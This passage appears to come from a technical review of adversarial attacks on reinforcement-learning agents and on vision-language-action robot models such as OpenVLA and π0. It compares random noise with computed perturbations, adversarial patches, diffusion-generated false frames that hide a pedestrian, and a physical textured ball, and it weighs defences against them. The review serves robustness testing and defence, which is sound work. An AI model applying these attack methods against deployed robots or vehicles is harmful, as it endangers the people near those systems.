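Under noise, eleven of the twelve agents lost less than 4 per cent of their return, and some gained. PA-AD reduced the return of each of those eleven by at least 27 per cent. On Ant, the ATLA agent scored 5,366 under noise and 220 under PA-AD, while the SA-PPO agent scored 4,986 and −1,296. A noise test also doesn't correctly rank the agents by their resistance to attack. On Walker2d, SA-PPO did best of the three under noise and worst under PA-AD.

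The end-to-end attack also made SA-PPO look more robust than it was. It had been the strongest known attack on these robots, and the SA-PPO agent on Ant kept more than half its return under it. A defence that has survived every attack so far may still fail under a new one. This also applies to PA-ATLA, whose Hopper agent was trained against PA-AD and kept a return of 2,521 under that attack but only 1,529 under the end-to-end attack.

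PA-ATLA still had the best worst-case performance on all four robots, and it needed fewer training steps than ATLA. Sun and colleagues report that it also made Atari agents more robust to perturbations of up to three grey levels. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alternating training, because the ATLA agents also had a recurrent memory and used SA-PPO's penalty.

Some protection greatly lowers an agent's return even when nothing interferes with it. Of the three HalfCheetah agents, the one trained with SA-PPO lost the smallest share of its return to the PA-AD attack, but it scored only 3,632 without interference, about half the ordinary agent's 7,117.

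### How strong the training attacks should be

An attacker that is too weak teaches the agent little, while one that is too strong can make the task impossible, leaving the agent no reward to learn from. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right strength depends on where the agent is. In their example, an agent on open ground can recover from a badly distorted observation, but on a narrow bridge the same distortion makes a fall almost certain. If the bridge is the only way across, no amount of training helps.

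They therefore limit the attack by what it leaves achievable. Let Q be the best expected return from a given state and action without an attacker, and Q_w the best under the worst permitted attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent adapted to it could still get at least

Q_w + α(Q − Q_w).

If the clean value is 10, the worst-case value is 0 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave the agent able to achieve a value of at least 6. This permits strong perturbations on open ground but only weak ones on the bridge.

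A network estimates the return for 40 candidate perturbation sizes. The method finds the largest size that keeps the estimated return above the limit. It then draws the size it uses at random from a distribution based on that largest size, so the agent also faces weaker and stronger attacks.

Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, starting from an agent already trained with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. Agents retrained at one fixed attack strength resisted attacks of that strength, but resisted much weaker or stronger ones poorly. Agents retrained at strengths drawn from a uniform distribution were protected against a wider range of attacks. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 scored higher than both at every attack strength tested, and also without an attack.

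The poor carry-over contradicts Kos and Song's results in Pong, where agents trained at one FGSM strength withstood others. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the number of inputs, the algorithm and the kind of action. Kos and Song also tested only three levels, too few to show in detail how resistance changes with attack strength. The Pong result from Tekgul and colleagues, a sudden collapse between ε = 0.01 and 0.02, agrees better with Schott and colleagues, but nobody has yet shown that reward-preserving training works for agents that see pixels.

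### Guarantees from deliberate noise

If 1,000 noisy copies of a frame all give the same action, then noise changes the action less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. A flat decision boundary would then be at least 2.75σ from the clean frame. For four stacked Atari frames, that distance is only about one sixtieth of the length of the noise. A curved boundary may be even closer.

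Randomised smoothing closes that loophole by making noise part of the policy. In its simplest form, the agent makes many copies of each frame, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every copy, and plays the action that the network chooses most often. Suppose that one action wins a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker then changes the frame by a Euclidean length r, that action still wins at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

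of them, where Φ is the same normal distribution function as before. The action keeps its majority as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

The proof makes no assumption about the network. Changing the frame moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap. The formula gives the largest drop in probability that any set of images can have when the cloud moves that far, which occurs when the set has a flat boundary. The limit σΦ⁻¹(p) is the distance Ford and colleagues calculated for a linear model, but here it is a guarantee for every network.

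The guarantee covers only small changes. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, it holds for changes up to a length of 0.233. Spread evenly over four stacked frames, that is 0.0014 per pixel, about a third of a grey level. To get this guarantee, the agent has to play with noise of standard deviation 25 grey levels added to its input, well beyond the noise that ruined the play of Kos and Song's ordinary agent. The smoothed agent can't play under this noise unless it has been trained on noise.

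Keeping the majority action on each frame doesn't by itself protect the return, since one wrong move can lead to states that nobody has checked. A version of the guarantee covers the whole episode. The agent adds noise once to each new frame and acts on the result. Let p now be the probability that the agent wins the game without an attacker, and let r be the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the attacker's changes. The same formula then gives a lower bound on the agent's probability of winning under attack. This bound holds even if the attacker reacts to events in the game, as long as the attacker can't foresee the noise.

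For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, if an attacker changes every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame by 0.001, the agent's guaranteed winning probability is 93 per cent. If the attacker changes ten frames this way, the guarantee drops to 37 per cent, and if they change every frame in a game of 1,250, it is practically zero. These are minimums, and the agent may do far better. But the guarantee is much more useful against brief attacks than against the constant ones in most of the experiments.

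### Natural changes to the picture

All these defences assume that the attacker's change is small, whether measured at each pixel or across the whole image. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel breaks that assumption because pixels at the edges of objects change completely, even though a person barely notices the shift.

Korkmaz tested six such changes in 2023: brightness and contrast, blurring, rotation, shifting, a slight change of perspective, and the artefacts left by image compression. None requires access to the agent. In Pong, for example, she rotated the picture by 3 degrees, or shifted it by two pixels in one direction and one in the other. The table gives the fall in return as a percentage of the most the agent could lose, for double DQN agents with and without a defence:

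| Change | BankHeist: SA-MDP | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-MDP | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88 | 96 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression artefacts | 96 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Perspective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Blurring | 0 | 99 | 98 | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| Rotation | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
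| Shifting | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The defences gave almost no protection against these changes, except that blurring didn't affect the SA-MDP agent in BankHeist. The results can't establish Korkmaz's claim that defended agents are *less* robust than ordinary ones, because nearly every agent lost almost all of its performance.

Her better evidence comes from varying the strength of each change. Brightening the picture by 3.1 to 20 made the defended agents collapse but hardly affected the ordinary agent. Her other settings suggest that pixel values run from 0 to 255, so 3.1 would be about 0.012 on a scale of 0 to 1. That lies between the ε at which Tekgul and colleagues' SA-MDP agent still played perfect Pong and the ε at which it failed. A defended agent can therefore fail just outside the range it trained for, even when the change is uniform and not computed to attack it.

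Kos and Song's noise brightened the picture by about six grey levels at β = 0.05. An ordinary agent tolerated a larger increase in brightness in Korkmaz's test, so the speckle, rather than the brightening, may have caused most of the drop in their agent's performance. The two agents used different algorithms, though, so the question remains open.

Korkmaz explains the weakness in terms of spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. Computed perturbations mostly add fine detail, so training against them teaches the agent to resist such changes, whereas changes in brightness and perspective affect the image's broad structure. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) summarises related findings that defended agents still rely on fragile features that black-box attacks can exploit, and cope less well with unfamiliar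 conditions than ordinary agents.

Some of Korkmaz's changes are hard to call imperceptible. In the game Riverraid, she multiplied every pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which turns every pixel with a value below about 115 black. She judges similarity with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. By that measure, most of the natural changes were closer to the original than a computed perturbation was, but an agent could reasonably fail after losing the detail in the dark half of the picture.

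### SHIFT and realistic false frames

Some recent defences clean the image before the agent acts on it. They use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step, to reconstruct what the true frame probably looked like. This works well against adversarial perturbations because these perturbations resemble noise and don't move the objects in the scene.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same tool for an attack called SHIFT. They are unconnected with the separate teams that developed PA-AD and the critical point attack. Their diffusion model learns from ordinary play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, two signals also steer each generation step. One pushes the image towards frames that would make the agent choose an action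 with a low Q-value in the true state. The other uses a network trained to reproduce clean frames, and pushes the image away from anything the network reproduces badly. The attacker needs the agent's policy and Q-values, but can use the same diffusion model against any agent in that environment.

SHIFT has two versions. In a driving example, both make a car keep driving as it approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it. SHIFT-O bases each false frame on what has really happened, but removes the pedestrian. SHIFT-I bases each false frame on the earlier false frames, building up an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

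Sun, Liu and colleagues tested an ordinary DQN agent and five defences. SA-DQN is the SA-MDP method, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN also train for the worst case, and DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to clean the image. These are the returns when the attacker steers a quarter of the frames, choosing those where the best and worst Q-values are furthest apart:

| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
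|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 19.6 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 26.8 | 20.8 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.0 | −21.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| DP-DQN | −9.2 | −21.0 | 28.0 | 7.4 |
| DMBP | −9.8 | −20.2 | 31.0 | 14.6 |

No defence stopped the attacks in Pong, though cleaning the image helped against SHIFT-O. The SHIFT-I columns make the attack look better than it is, because SHIFT-I replaces every frame with a false one, including those between the steered frames, to keep the sequence consistent. Its injection count therefore isn't comparable with SHIFT-O's.

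In Freeway, the defences kept more of the return. Sun, Liu and colleagues write that SHIFT lowers returns by more than half, but SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN always made at least 19 crossings, more than half of the 34 that an ordinary agent makes when it isn't attacked. In AirSim, a driving simulator, attacking every frame with SHIFT-O left the ordinary agent with 9.8 of its 40.3 points and SA-DQN with 5.4. This seems to support Korkmaz's claim that defended agents can be more fragile, but SA-DQN may also have driven worse without the attack.

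In Freeway, the DP-DQN agent's return depended strongly on the kind of change made to the picture. The return was 29.0 under PA-AD with a bound of 15 grey levels, 27.2 when the picture was rotated by one degree, 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT-O lowered the return more than rotation did, even though it changed the agent's action on fewer steps (23 per cent against 27 per cent), as one would expect of an attack that aims for actions with low Q-values.

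For an attack that generates frames with a diffusion model, the right baseline would be frames from the same model without the push towards bad actions, rather than random noise. Sun, Liu and colleagues varied the strength of that push and found that a stronger push changed more of the agent's actions but made the images less realistic.

Unlike a failure under FGSM, a failure under SHIFT can be one that a human would share. If the pedestrian is missing from a realistic image, a human driver who saw only that image would drive on too. Training the policy to ignore small changes can't restore information that the frame no longer contains, so the remaining defence is to detect the attack. Under SHIFT-O, objects can vanish abruptly between frames, which may reveal the attack. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but a single true frame is enough to reveal it.

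## Robot policies driven by camera images

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs a robot movement. These models are far larger than Atari agents and learn differently. Several studies from 2025 compared the effects of adversarial perturbations and random noise on the models' camera images.

### How the models work and how they learned

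Most of the studies attack OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. Its two image encoders turn a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels into features. A projection layer converts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model then predicts the next action. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an action as seven values: three changes of position, three of rotation, and whether the gripper is open. The model picks each change from 256 evenly spaced bins, which makes control a classification problem.

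OpenVLA and the other models in the main noise comparisons learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The others are OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA), SpatialVLA and π0, which generates a continuous trajectory instead of choosing discrete action bins. The tests use versions fine-tuned on demonstrations of the test tasks. Each group of tasks has its own OpenVLA model, while a single π0 model handles all of them.

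The results therefore extend the Atari findings only by analogy. Sun and colleagues blamed the fragility of DQN agents largely on Q-values that lie close together, but a network trained by imitation has no Q-values. When two of its action bins are almost equally likely, they are often neighbours and produce almost the same movement. Wang, Han and colleagues note that shifting the choice by one bin hardly affects the robot. Noise mostly changes close decisions, so it may do little harm here for that reason alone.

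The noise comparisons all use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial tests whether the robot can tell where things are, Object tests whether it handles the right item, Goal tests whether it carries out different goals, and Long tests whether it completes several steps in a row. Each episode either succeeds or fails, so damage here means a rise in the failure rate. Without interference, OpenVLA fails about a quarter of all episodes and nearly half of those in Long.

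### Faint noise over the whole image

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, tested OpenVLA with uniform noise and with a computed perturbation under the same bound. Their attacker has access to the image encoders and the projection layer but not the language model, and so can't calculate which action a change will cause. The attacker instead maximises

1 − cos(F(x + δ), F(x)),

where F gives the projected features and cos is their cosine similarity. This makes the features that reach the language model as unlike the true ones as possible. The gradient of this loss is zero on the clean frame, so the attacker starts from random noise and then takes gradient steps of one grey level. Every frame gets a new perturbation.

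These are the failure rates, averaged over 2,000 episodes (50 for each of the 40 tasks), with as many gradient steps as ε has grey levels:

| Bound ε | Uniform noise | ADVLA attack |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| 2/255 | 24.3% | 39.2% |
| 4/255 | 25.2% | 90.7% |
| 8/255 | 23.9% | 100% |

Noise raised the failure rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.3 points, and stronger noise did not cause more failures, so there is no sign that noise did any harm. For noise at 4/255, the paper gives a rate of 24.25 per cent in one table and 25.15 in two others, but both are close to the unperturbed rate. With six gradient steps instead of four, the attack at 4/255 made every episode fail.

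The attack at 2/255 raised the failure rate by 16 points, and noise at 8/255 did not come close to that. Noise would therefore need a bound more than four times as large to do the same damage, and the real factor could be much higher. For a linear score with Gaussian weights and the 150,528 values in one of these images, uniform noise would need a bound about 540 times as large to have the same typical effect, which is far beyond the range of a pixel.

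Limiting the attack to the tenth of the image with the highest attention weights (a measure of how much the encoder draws on each part) made almost no difference to the failure rate, which was 39.1 per cent at 2/255 and 91.4 per cent at 4/255. By Godfrey and colleagues' rule, an attacker restricted to a tenth of the pixels should need an ε ten times as large, but that rule is for pixels chosen at random, and the pixels here were mostly on the robot's arm.

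Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, also compared noise with computed changes at ε = 4/255. Their white-box attack tries to freeze the robot by making the model output the code for doing nothing or for ending the sequence of actions. The attacker doesn't know what instruction the user will give, so the full method computes each image against 20 instructions, repeatedly rewording them to make freezing harder. The table gives the percentage of images that froze the model, which is not the same as the percentage of failed tasks:

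| Model | Random noise | Gradient attack, one instruction | Gradient attack, 20 instructions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0 | 20.1 | 49.0 | 73.3 |
| OpenVLA | 8.3 | 17.0 | 92.0 | 95.4 |
| π0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 25.4 | 59.8 |

Random noise never froze SpatialVLA or π0, but it froze OpenVLA in 8.3 per cent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because Wang, Li and colleagues give no figure for clean images, and staying still is sometimes the right action for a robot.

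The gradient attack on one instruction did little better than noise against π0. The attacker had the model's weights but computed the perturbation for a different instruction than the model received. As with transfer from a poor substitute network, a gradient helps only if it matches the input the target receives.

Larger networks may be harder to attack, as Sun and colleagues suggested. Wang, Li and colleagues' attack hardly ever froze SpatialVLA at ε = 1/255, whereas FGSM at a twentieth of that bound caused most of the possible damage to a DQN agent in Pong. But freezing a robot requires one particular output, and the ADVLA attacker doesn't use the actions at all. Neither attack is designed to find the smallest change that would make a task fail.

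### Random and adversarial patches

An attacker needs access to the video feed to perturb a whole image, but can print a patch, a small area with arbitrary colours, and place it in view of the camera. Wang, Han and colleagues designed three patch attacks on OpenVLA. UADA pushes parts of the action towards their furthest extremes, UPA turns the arm away from its intended path, and TMA tries to make the robot perform an action the attacker has chosen.

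They also introduced a baseline that later work adopted, a patch with values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so this noise is very strong. If the program clips values to this range, about half of the patch's values become 0 and about 16 per cent become 1. The patch also hides part of the image, because it replaces the pixels underneath.

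Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this baseline with patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5 per cent of the image. Their attack, EDPA, needs only the encoders. It changes the image features as much as possible, along with their similarity to the words of the instruction. These are the failure rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

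| Model and tasks | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 14.1 | 34.8 | 100 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 12.0 | 39.2 | 100 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 26.9 | 37.9 | 100 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 48.1 | 74.9 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all four suites | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π0, all four suites | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

With a random patch in view, OpenVLA failed in 35 to 75 per cent of episodes, but it would have failed in many of those anyway. The patch raised the failure rate by 11 to 27 percentage points. On average, it did 29 per cent as much damage as the adversarial patch on OpenVLA, 19 per cent on OpenVLA-OFT and 15 per cent on π0. The OpenVLA figure overstates the random patch's relative effect, because the adversarial patch had reached the maximum failure rate.

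OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each view. They suggest that the extra view makes these models more robust, though the models differ in other ways.

A random patch can do harm by hiding part of the scene or by adding a texture that the model has never seen. A plain grey patch in the same place would separate the two effects, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one. In their maps of OpenVLA's attention weights, the weights stayed mostly on the arm and the objects when the patch was random, but moved to the patch when it was an EDPA patch. This hints that hiding part of the scene may account for much of the damage from random patches.

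The adversarial patches, including those made with UADA and UPA, contain shapes that look like a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders have overfitted to the arm, which appears in every image from the main camera during training. Like the false ball in Pong, such a patch imitates an object the policy depends on. Random pixels are extremely unlikely to resemble one.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder on adversarial patches so that its features would stay close to those of the clean image. Afterwards, random patches barely raised the model's average failure rate, from 26.8 to 27.2 per cent. But the model still failed 65.8 per cent of episodes under EDPA and 78.3 per cent under UADA, so a safety test that used only random patches would have missed its vulnerability to adversarial ones.

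Some computed patches may be no better than random ones. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) let the attacker design a fixed patch of 42 by 42 pixels from only the first frames of an episode. The paper's own method, given 40 frames, succeeded in 72 to 90 per cent of episodes. UADA, another team's method, was given ten frames and succeeded in only 12 to 33 per cent, less than the failure rates Xu and colleagues found with slightly larger random patches. The 2026 study didn't test a random patch, so it can't show whether computing the patch helped in such cases. The two papers may also count failures differently, since UADA's 12 per cent was on Long, where OpenVLA fails nearly half the time without a patch.

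### Strong noise, and why its kind matters

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, tested OpenVLA with six kinds of noise over the whole image and with adversarial patches computed from the model's weights. These are the failure rates in per cent:

| Change to the image | Setting | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ = 30 | 21 | 87 | 19 | 67 |
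| Uniform noise | σ = 250 | 29 | 90 | 21 | 67 |
| Speckle noise | 0.3 | 33 | 87 | 45 | 50 |
| Pseudo-random pattern | σ = 30 | 24 | 97 | 24 | 71 |
| Randomisation borrowed from data privacy | 0.02 | 14 | 67 | 86 | 33 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.02 | 76 | 97 | 83 | 83 |
| Adversarial patch resembling an object | – | 64 | 67 | 78 | 95 |
| Adversarial patch on the arm | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

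Averaged over the suites, the failure rate was 48 per cent with Gaussian noise, 85 per cent with salt-and-pepper noise and 100 per cent with the patch on the arm. Noise looks much more harmful here than in the ADVLA experiments, and the most obvious reason is that it is larger. On a scale of 0 to 255, Gaussian noise with σ = 30 typically changes a pixel by 30 levels, compared with 4.6 for uniform noise at ε = 8/255. Over a 224 by 224 image, the Gaussian noise has a Euclidean length of about 46 and the uniform noise about 7. One of Xu and colleagues' random patches, on a mid-grey background, has a length of about 38 even though it alters only a twentieth of the pixels, because it changes them so much.

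The actual noise in Yan and colleagues' test may have been weaker than this. They captured images at 768 by 768 pixels and shrank them to 224 by 224. If they added the noise before shrinking, averaging neighbouring pixels could have cut it to less than a third.

The results behind the 48 per cent also differ widely between suites. Yan and colleagues don't report how often the policy failed without interference, so the baseline here is Xu and colleagues' figures for OpenVLA. Against that baseline, Gaussian noise raised the failure rate by about 75 percentage points in Object, 19 in Long and 7 in Spatial, while the rate in Goal was lower than with no noise. These comparisons are rough because Yan and colleagues stopped every episode after 200 steps. Wang, Han and colleagues' 2026 study allowed 280 steps for Object and 520 for Long, so some of the failures may have come from the shorter limit.

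Yan and colleagues may also have counted episodes differently. Five trials of each of ten tasks would give 50 episodes per suite, but their percentages for noise fit totals of 42, 30, 42 and 24. They may have left out episodes that the model failed without interference. The unperturbed failure rate would then automatically be zero, and the whole 48 per cent would be due to the noise. With so few episodes, chance could also move a single suite's result by 10 points or more.

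The size of the noise probably doesn't explain why the model's success rate was much lower with salt-and-pepper noise than with Gaussian noise (21 against 76 per cent in Spatial, and 19 against 83 per cent in Goal). Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or white. If the setting of 0.02 is the share of pixels it changes, it alters about 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. On a mid-grey image, its Euclidean length would be about 27, compared with 46 for the Gaussian noise. The typical effect of independent zero-mean noise on a linear score depends only on that length, so if the model behaved like a linear score, salt-and-pepper noise should have done less harm than Gaussian noise.

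Yan and colleagues suggest that sharp, local changes in brightness disrupt the image features more than evenly spread noise does. This fits the salt-and-pepper result, but the evidence for speckle noise is weaker than they claim. Their text reports an average failure rate of 83.3 per cent for speckle noise, but the figure in their table is about 54 per cent. Some settings are also unclear. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 250 grey levels would obscure the picture, yet it did about as much damage as Gaussian noise at 30.

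The adversarial patch on the arm shows how vulnerable the model is there, but Yan and colleagues didn't test a random patch in the same place, so some of the failures might have come from covering the arm with anything.

Newer models can cope with some realistic noise. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the LIBERO benchmark with seven kinds of change, including sensor noise. They found that models' success fell from 95 per cent to below 30 with changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, a newer model with no extra training for these changes, succeeded in 96.8 per cent of episodes on the standard tasks, 90.2 per cent with sensor noise and 80.0 per cent over all seven kinds of change. The noisy tasks aren't an exact copy of the standard ones, so the gap of under seven points is only a rough measure of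 the harm from noise.

### Physical robots and reinforcement learning

In 2024, Wang, Han and colleagues reported that their adversarial patches also worked outside simulation, raising task failures by 43 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent in simulation.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attacked π0 and RDT, a 1.2-billion-parameter model for two-armed robots. RDT learned from more than a million recorded trajectories and then from 6,000 demonstrations on two-armed robots. Their attack is a ball with a 3 cm radius and a computed texture, a physical form of universal perturbation. They computed the texture without using the models' weights. At each step, they made two versions of the texture by changing it slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, ran the robot in simulation with each, and moved the texture towards the more harmful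 version.

On a physical two-armed robot, placing a ball with a computed pattern on the table cut the average success rate over five tasks from 43 to 18 per cent for the policy RDT and from 60 to 28 per cent for π0. Yang and colleagues didn't test a plain ball or one with a random texture, so they can't tell how much of the drop came from the pattern rather than from an unfamiliar object on the table.

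This control matters because, in their simulations, random changes to the scene harmed π0 about as much as the adversarial ball did. Averaged over the 13 tasks, the ball lowered the success rate on a clear table by 32 percentage points for RDT and 40 for π0. Random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects, without the ball, lowered it by about 26 and 41 points. Adding the ball to such scenes reduced success further, to about 2 per cent, but a plain ball might have reduced it somewhat too.

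Some vision-language-action models learn partly by reinforcement learning. *RobustVLA* (2025) fine-tunes a model through its own interaction with the environment, then tests it with shifted, rotated, recoloured and partly covered images. It also tests the model with Gaussian noise added to the robot's actions, which the fine-tuned model withstood better than the alternatives. None of these tests uses an adversarial perturbation, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning changes the gap between the effects of noise and an attack. Running uniform noise and the ADVLA attack on the same model before and after such fine-tuning would test this directly.
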